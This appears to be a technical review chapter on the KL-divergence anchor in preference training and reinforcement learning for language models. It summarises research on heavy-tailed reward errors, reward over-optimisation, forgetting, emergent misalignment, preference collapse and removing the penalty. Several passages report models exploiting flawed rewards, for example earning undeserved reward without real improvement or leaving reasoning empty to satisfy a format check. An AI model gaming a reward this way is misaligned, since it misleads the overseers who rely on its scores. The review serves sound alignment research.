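A stronger penalty can always limit exploitation if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

Suppose the reference has a probability of 1/t² of writing an answer that gets t points of undeserved reward. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average learned reward rises by about 10 points whatever t is, but its divergence from the reference shrinks as t grows. The last column shows the divergence for a light tail, where the reference's probability is e^(−t) instead.

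| Undeserved reward t | Reference's probability, 1/t² | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the bottom row, the policy writes ordinary answers 99.99% of the time, so its true quality has hardly changed. Even β = 1,000 would subtract only 1.3 points from a gain of 10, and for any larger β, the penalty is still too small at some larger t. With the light tail, the penalty is about 10β points, so it exceeds the gain for any β above 1.

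The general theorem applies whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. For any reward target and any positive limit on divergence from the reference, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the high reward can come with no real improvement in quality.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the anchor raises true quality without bound if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues' falling curves don't fit this result, which suggests that at least one of its assumptions fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality.

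To see which case real reward models resemble, the researchers examined one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that Starling overrated. Using the best example in 1% of answers would increase divergence from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise reward by only 0.026 points. These results suggest light tails, but the researchers tested only two reward models and measured total reward instead of the error itself.

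The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. A model with a limited response length can write only finitely many texts, so its reward can't be strictly heavy-tailed, although very large errors could have the same practical effect. Capping the reward rules out the problem, but holding the divergence at a target doesn't, because a policy can earn huge undeserved rewards without exceeding the target.

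Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that does this and proves that the resulting method resists over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO. Chi-squared averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm, so it penalises large increases much more heavily. In the heavy-tail example, the chi-squared divergence stays close to 100 in every row. For tails that fall more slowly than 1/t², it shrinks as t grows, and the protection fails again.

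### Losing earlier abilities

A weak anchor can also erase abilities unrelated to the new task, even when the training data are correct. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. The number of parameters they trained was less than 0.5% of the number in each model. The table shows points lost on six general tests and gained on the new tasks. Replay means adding one passage of ordinary web text for every training example.

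| β | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 14 billion | Average loss, four sizes | Average new-task gain | Average loss with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Without an anchor, the largest model lost so much of its earlier ability that it scored below the untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Setting β to 0.001 nearly halved the average loss of ability and slightly improved learning on the new tasks. Combining β = 0.001 with replay cut that loss to less than a fifth while keeping full performance on the new tasks. The penalty here is added to a supervised loss, so Riemer and colleagues' β values don't transfer directly to preference training.

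Preference training can cause similar losses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained on HH with DPO or IPO became significantly worse at GSM8K, MATH and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The paper's method, which adds a separate term to keep the model near its reference, preserved those scores. So IPO's finite target on each pair was not enough to protect unrelated abilities.

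Reinforcement learning usually forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, linked forgetting to KL divergence and found the same link in a small image-classification network. Lambert reports their explanation that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so each update stays close to what the model already does. Supervised examples can be arbitrarily far from that, so a developer who trains on other people's text has a greater need for an explicit anchor.

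### Misbehaviour that spreads

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to everyday questions.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty prevents the spread. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on insecure code or subtly harmful advice, then asked it general questions. The table gives the share of harmful answers, which was 0.08% before training. The last column shows an alternative that adds 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples. The researchers chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals.

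| Training data | No defence | KL penalty, strength 0.1 | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers in every case, though each figure comes from a single run. Its effect on accuracy depended on the task. On arithmetic problems with the symbols' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6% on questions in Faroese, but lowered it from 90.7% to 87.7% in reinforcement learning on maths problems. The selected examples prevented misalignment at least as well as the penalty and didn't stop the model from learning the arithmetic task.

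The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a little further training without the penalty brought back the broad misalignment. A provider that lets customers continue training a model would therefore need to apply the defence every time they do so.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the related problem of fine-tuning passing on unwanted traits that aren't apparent in the data. It uses a KL penalty that weakens during training and examines how the penalty's timing and strength affect the traits and the intended task.

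### Warning signs and responses

No study has tracked all the signs below in a single run. Their order is inferred from when they appeared in separate experiments, and some may appear at the same time.

1. **The divergence passes the range covered by small test runs.** Answers may still be improving. Save a checkpoint and ask people to rate fresh responses from the current policy, then retrain the reward model on those ratings. In DPO, save several checkpoints within the first quarter of the data.
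2. **The learned reward rises while an independent score stays flat.** Lambert describes an experiment that split the preference data between two reward models, one for training and one for testing. Improvements stopped transferring to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Stop and return to the checkpoint with the best independent score. Include some human ratings, because two reward models trained on the same raters' choices can share a flaw.
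3. **The gradient grows after it has settled.** In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a judge model, this coincided with the collapse in true accuracy. Read the highest-scoring answers before continuing. If they exploit the reward, go back a checkpoint and add gradient regularisation or a larger β. A brief jump just after a reference reset is normal.
4. **More responses look unlike the reference's.** Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this inside a reward model that they train to discard information irrelevant to preferences. They flag a response if its internal representation would be among the most unusual 1% for the supervised fine-tuned model. If the flagged share climbs well above 1%, have people rate those responses, and stop if they find them worse. This check needs Miao and colleagues' type of reward model, or a similar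 one.
5. **Answers develop a habit.** They may become longer, more flattering or full of odd formatting. Correct the labels or the reward model first, since a stronger anchor makes the habit less frequent but leaves the incentive in place.
6. **Scores fall on unrelated tests.** Mix in general text or raise β, and restart from a checkpoint that still has the lost ability. Choose the tests before training, and include skills that the preference data never mention.
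7. **The model writes broken text or gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.** Discard the run. Check the training data for narrow but harmful examples, then restart from the reference with a stronger anchor and a small share of well-behaved examples.

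## When the anchor is too strong

A strong anchor limits the damage from a bad reward, but it also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Similarly, giving full weight to data from an incompatible old trial biases a new trial's estimate.

### Bias that survives a perfect reward

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model that represents the raters' preferences exactly. As in the earlier check for conflict, the best policy's log-odds on response A over response B are the reference's log-odds plus Δr/β, where Δr is A's lead in reward. Under Bradley–Terry, Δr is also the log-odds that a rater prefers A. The policy therefore matches the raters' split when β = 1 and the reference gives both answers equal probability, but it usually doesn't when the reference favors one answer.

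| Reference's probability of A | Raters who prefer A | Policy's probability of A, β = 1 | Policy's probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, the reference already gives the answer favoured by most raters a probability above 60%. No β can bring the policy down to 60%, because the reward only raises that probability further. In the bottom row, β = 1 is above the reversal threshold, so the policy still gives the higher probability to the answer that most raters reject. A β of about 0.16 would make the policy match the raters on that prompt, but it would be wrong for the other two.

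In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference gives one answer nearly all the probability, and the tuned model does not reflect the preferences of raters who favor the other. They sampled pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference usually gave one response almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's probabilities were much more even. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, since longer responses are less probable. If so, much of the reference's bias is toward short answers and has little to do with opinions.

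*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses "preference collapse" for training without a KL penalty. The log-odds formula is consistent with both accounts. When β is small, Δr/β dominates, and the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred. When β is large, the reference's log-odds dominate. A developer with a one-sided model should therefore check whether it favours the raters' majority answer, which calls for a larger β, or the reference's, which calls for a smaller one.

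### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would remove the bias. Suppose training maximises the average of r + R(π), where R depends only on the probability π that the policy gives a response. At the optimum, r + R + π·R′ is the same for every response. To match the raters, r must also equal log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

(π·R)′ = −log π + constant, so R = −log π + C1 + C2/π

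The terms with C1 and C2 add the same total for every policy, so only −log π matters. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which has a weight of 1. The objective is therefore the same as soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0, which does not depend on the reference.

OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text when its fine-tuning ignored the reference, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Xiao and colleagues suggest the text was unnatural because meaningless responses outnumber meaningful ones. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so adding one arbitrary token to a response creates 50,272 variants. A reward lead of 10 points multiplies a response's probability by only about 22,000, which isn't enough to outweigh them.

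Their working version therefore uses the reference again. It rewards entropy on text whose probability under the reference is at or above a chosen threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty to everything else. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's choices and the reward model's on pairs of responses. At β = 1, the new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, which is closer to normal practice, the reduction for Llama-2-7B was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

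The improvement came with much longer answers. At β = 1, Llama's average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. The measure is also agreement with a reward model, which may not reflect what people want from an answer. Xiao and colleagues call for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer. There seems to be no direct replication, although Slocum and colleagues also found in chat experiments that separating entropy from the anchor helps preserve variety.

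### Answers the reference never gives

If the reference gives a response zero probability, the policy can't learn it at any β above zero, because giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore restricts its analysis to policies that can produce exactly the same responses as the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for a response the reference can't produce.

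A power prior has the same limit, because zero raised to any positive exponent is still zero. If the historical evidence ruled out response rates above 40%, those rates would be ruled out at a0 = 0.01 as well as at a0 = 1. Real trial data don't rule out a range of rates like this. Even if none of 100 old patients responded, the old likelihood would be positive for every rate below 100%.

Language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every token a little. In practice, though, reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that it samples. Suppose a correct proof is e^50 times less likely under the reference than the usual wrong answer, and earns one more point of reward. At β = 0.02, the best policy would give both the same probability, but the odds of sampling the proof at the start of training are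 about one in 5 × 10^21. Lowering β further wouldn't help, so the developer would need to supply the proof, as a demonstration or in a preference pair.

A reference can also concentrate its probability too narrowly, even if it gives every action some probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied this outside language modelling. The experiment fixed a reference policy's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varied only the policy's spread. As the spread shrank, learning slowed or stopped.

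For normal distributions, moving the average action by 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the divergence if the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 nats if it is 0.01. The same β is therefore a far stronger anchor around an overconfident reference. Supervised fine-tuning that concentrates a language model's probability on a few wordings could plausibly strengthen the anchor in this way, in which case rebuilding the reference may work better than lowering β.

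### A cautious first stage and a worse second one

Developers often run DPO before reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger anchor during DPO gives reinforcement learning a less safe starting point.

Sahoo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three anchor strengths (β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K maths problems. The learned score came from three small reward models, and the true score was exact-answer accuracy. To measure damage, they divided each score by its starting value, subtracted the true score from the learned score, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The total was 31.1 at the smallest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the largest.

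Their explanation is that a strong anchor makes the model's answers less varied, that the reward models disagree more about this narrower set, and that reinforcement learning exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three DPO models had almost identical entropy, at 0.81 to 0.82, and in the proof in the paper's appendix, entropy rises with β, whereas their explanation requires it to fall.

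Xiao and colleagues' dialogue experiments also contradict the first step, because the entropy of Llama-2-7B under the ordinary penalty rose from 0.92 at β = 0.1 to 1.05 at β = 1. Theory doesn't support a general rule in either direction. In the earlier prompt where the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, variety is greatest at β = 0.455 and falls on both sides. The proposed explanation doesn't hold up well even on the maths task, and there is little reason to expect it to hold on other tasks.

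The damage figures also have problems. A larger β in the first stage also set a stronger penalty in the second, so the experiment changed both at once. The gap was negative most of the time, which means the true score had grown more than the learned one, relative to where each started. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. The most likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001, and dividing a later accuracy of 36% by that constant gives roughly 3 million. If so, the measure could record damage in that run only at steps with no correct answers.

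Three runs would also fall in increasing order one time in six by chance. Sahoo and colleagues ask for replication with more models and tasks. A better experiment would hold the second-stage penalty fixed, include first-stage strengths between 0.01 and 0.1, and report accuracy directly. Until then, the result supports testing both stages together but gives little reason to weaken the first-stage anchor.

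### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answer

On maths and coding tasks, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so new evidence is plentiful and mostly trustworthy. In a trial with this much new data, the old data would hardly matter. If 2,000 of 4,000 new patients responded, borrowing all 100 old patients would move the estimate from 50.0% to 49.5% and narrow the interval by about 1%. The effect of a fixed β doesn't weaken as evidence accumulates, so the developer has to lower β deliberately.

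Several teams have removed the KL penalty entirely. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Their full method scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the standard algorithm. However, their breakdown of the gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, so the paper doesn't show whether that change helped.

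Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and compared runs without the penalty to runs that subtracted it from the reward or added it to the loss. Training without the penalty was the most stable and gave the best average score on two maths tests and one science test. They found the same in an earlier experiment with a Llama 3.1 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They published the curves without exact figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

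Even a tiny penalty can limit a model's improvement. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at β = 0.001, then continuing from the resulting checkpoint with either the same β or no penalty. With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly towards zero as the model returned to its reference. Its AIME score also levelled off, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers used no penalty in the models they released.

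The optimum can't easily explain this. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always solves it needs a divergence of at least log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that minimum divergence is only 0.007 points, while the reward rises by almost a full point. The cause more likely lies in how training proceeds. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. *DAPO* points out that a problem provides no learning signal when every sampled answer is right. The same is true when every answer is wrong. On those problems, only the penalty acts on the model, pulling it towards the reference.

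Similarly, when *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The researchers tried a KL penalty at β = 0.001, but the reward plateaued. Limiting the size of each update worked better.

Other teams still find a penalty useful. The survey lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that kept one and improved substantially, and Ackermann and colleagues note that the Kimi team kept one for stability while the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a KL penalty preserved variety better than the alternatives tried, but the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss, so the team combined it with reference resets. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on visual-spatial problems easily collapsed without a penalty, and that β = 0.0001 was enough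 to prevent this. Kang and colleagues got their best fixed-strength result at the same value.

The anchor matters more when nothing outside the model checks the answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for its own confidence while training it on maths. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect on maths scores but a large effect on code tasks, which the model wasn't trained on. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested similar rewards on code and found that a penalty of 0.005 moderately slowed one model's collapse. This fits the borrowing analogy, since a model's confidence adds little independent evidence that its answer is right.

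### What the program doesn't check

A program that checks the final answer provides no evidence about whether the reasoning is readable, whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, or how well it handles other subjects. The reference model may be good at all of these. Similarly, a trial with 4,000 new patients settles a drug's response rate, but if nobody recorded side effects, an older trial may still be the best evidence on them.

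Some experiments show this kind of loss. In *APO* (2025), a model that answers questions about images reasoned better without a KL penalty, but with the penalty it was more stable and consistently did better on general benchmarks. The visual-spatial model learned to leave its reasoning section empty, because the reward depended only on the format and the answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model inserted more empty sections.

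Training without any restraint can even hurt the skill that the program checks. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, sorted into five groups by difficulty. Without restraint, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. With gradient regularisation, accuracy rose in all five groups over the same steps, so the model needed some restraint, but not necessarily an anchor.

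However, there is strong evidence that training on reasoning problems doesn't have to narrow what a model knows. After training without a penalty, Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3% for the pretrained model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, its score rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. But these are also tests that a program can mark, and the model had no earlier safety training to lose.

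A penalty may not protect breadth. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models hidden biases to study them. Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning had no measurable benefit on checks of the models' other abilities, although the samples were small. Riemer and colleagues, however, found a large protective effect in their writing tasks, so developers have to measure the benefit for their own training data.

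One compromise, inferred from how the penalty works, is to vary it by domain. The penalty directly restrains the model only on the prompts used to compute it, so a developer could leave maths prompts unpenalised and compute the penalty on a sample of ordinary conversations and safety tests. The model could then change how it reasons about maths while still being penalised for changing how it responds to those other prompts. Training on one domain still changes the network shared by all of them, so the developer would need to check the other domains regularly.

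### Telling a strong anchor from other problems

When the anchor is too strong, the reward stops rising while the divergence from the reference stays low. The model keeps making the reference's mistakes, and its answers improve when the developer halves β. In *ARMOR* (2026), training at β = 1 was stable but stagnant because the penalty discouraged every departure from the reference.

Poor reward models and short training runs can look similar at first, but the learning curve helps to tell them apart. Further divergence is worthwhile only while it raises the average reward by more than β per nat. With β = 0.1, if the latest nat of divergence raised the reward by 0.5, the anchor isn't yet the main obstacle and the run probably needs more steps. If it raised the reward by only 0.1, the penalty is cancelling the gain. The reward must be in the units that training uses, because some algorithms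 rescale it.

Three further tests compare the possible causes. Their expected results are inferences from how the penalty works.

| Test | Anchor too strong | Poor reward model | Too little training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer at the same β | Reward and divergence stay flat | Learned reward may rise, but independent scores don't | Reward and independent scores both rise |
| Halve β and repeat the run | Independent scores rise and the model repeats fewer of the reference's errors | Only the learned reward rises | Little changes |
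| Score correct answers to questions the reference gets wrong | Correct answers score higher | Wrong answers often score higher | Correct answers score higher |

For the last test, the developer should also sample the reference model many times on the same questions. If a correct answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, lowering β is unlikely to help, and the model needs demonstrations or easier problems first.

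Halving β in DPO also changes the size of each update, so an improvement may come from faster or slower learning rather than from the weaker anchor. Repeating the run at the original β with a few different learning rates would test this. The independent scores should also cover skills outside the training data.

Finally, two training programs can apply different penalties at the same β. *Scaling Up RL* describes a common penalty that adds ρ − log ρ − 1 for each sample, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the new model's. Its average equals the ordinary KL divergence. But if the program treats the samples as fixed and differentiates this expression, the average gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref, π). The forward divergence mainly penalises the model for dropping answers the reference would give, and is more lenient towards new ones. A developer who copies a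 β from another team's report should check which version of the penalty that team used.
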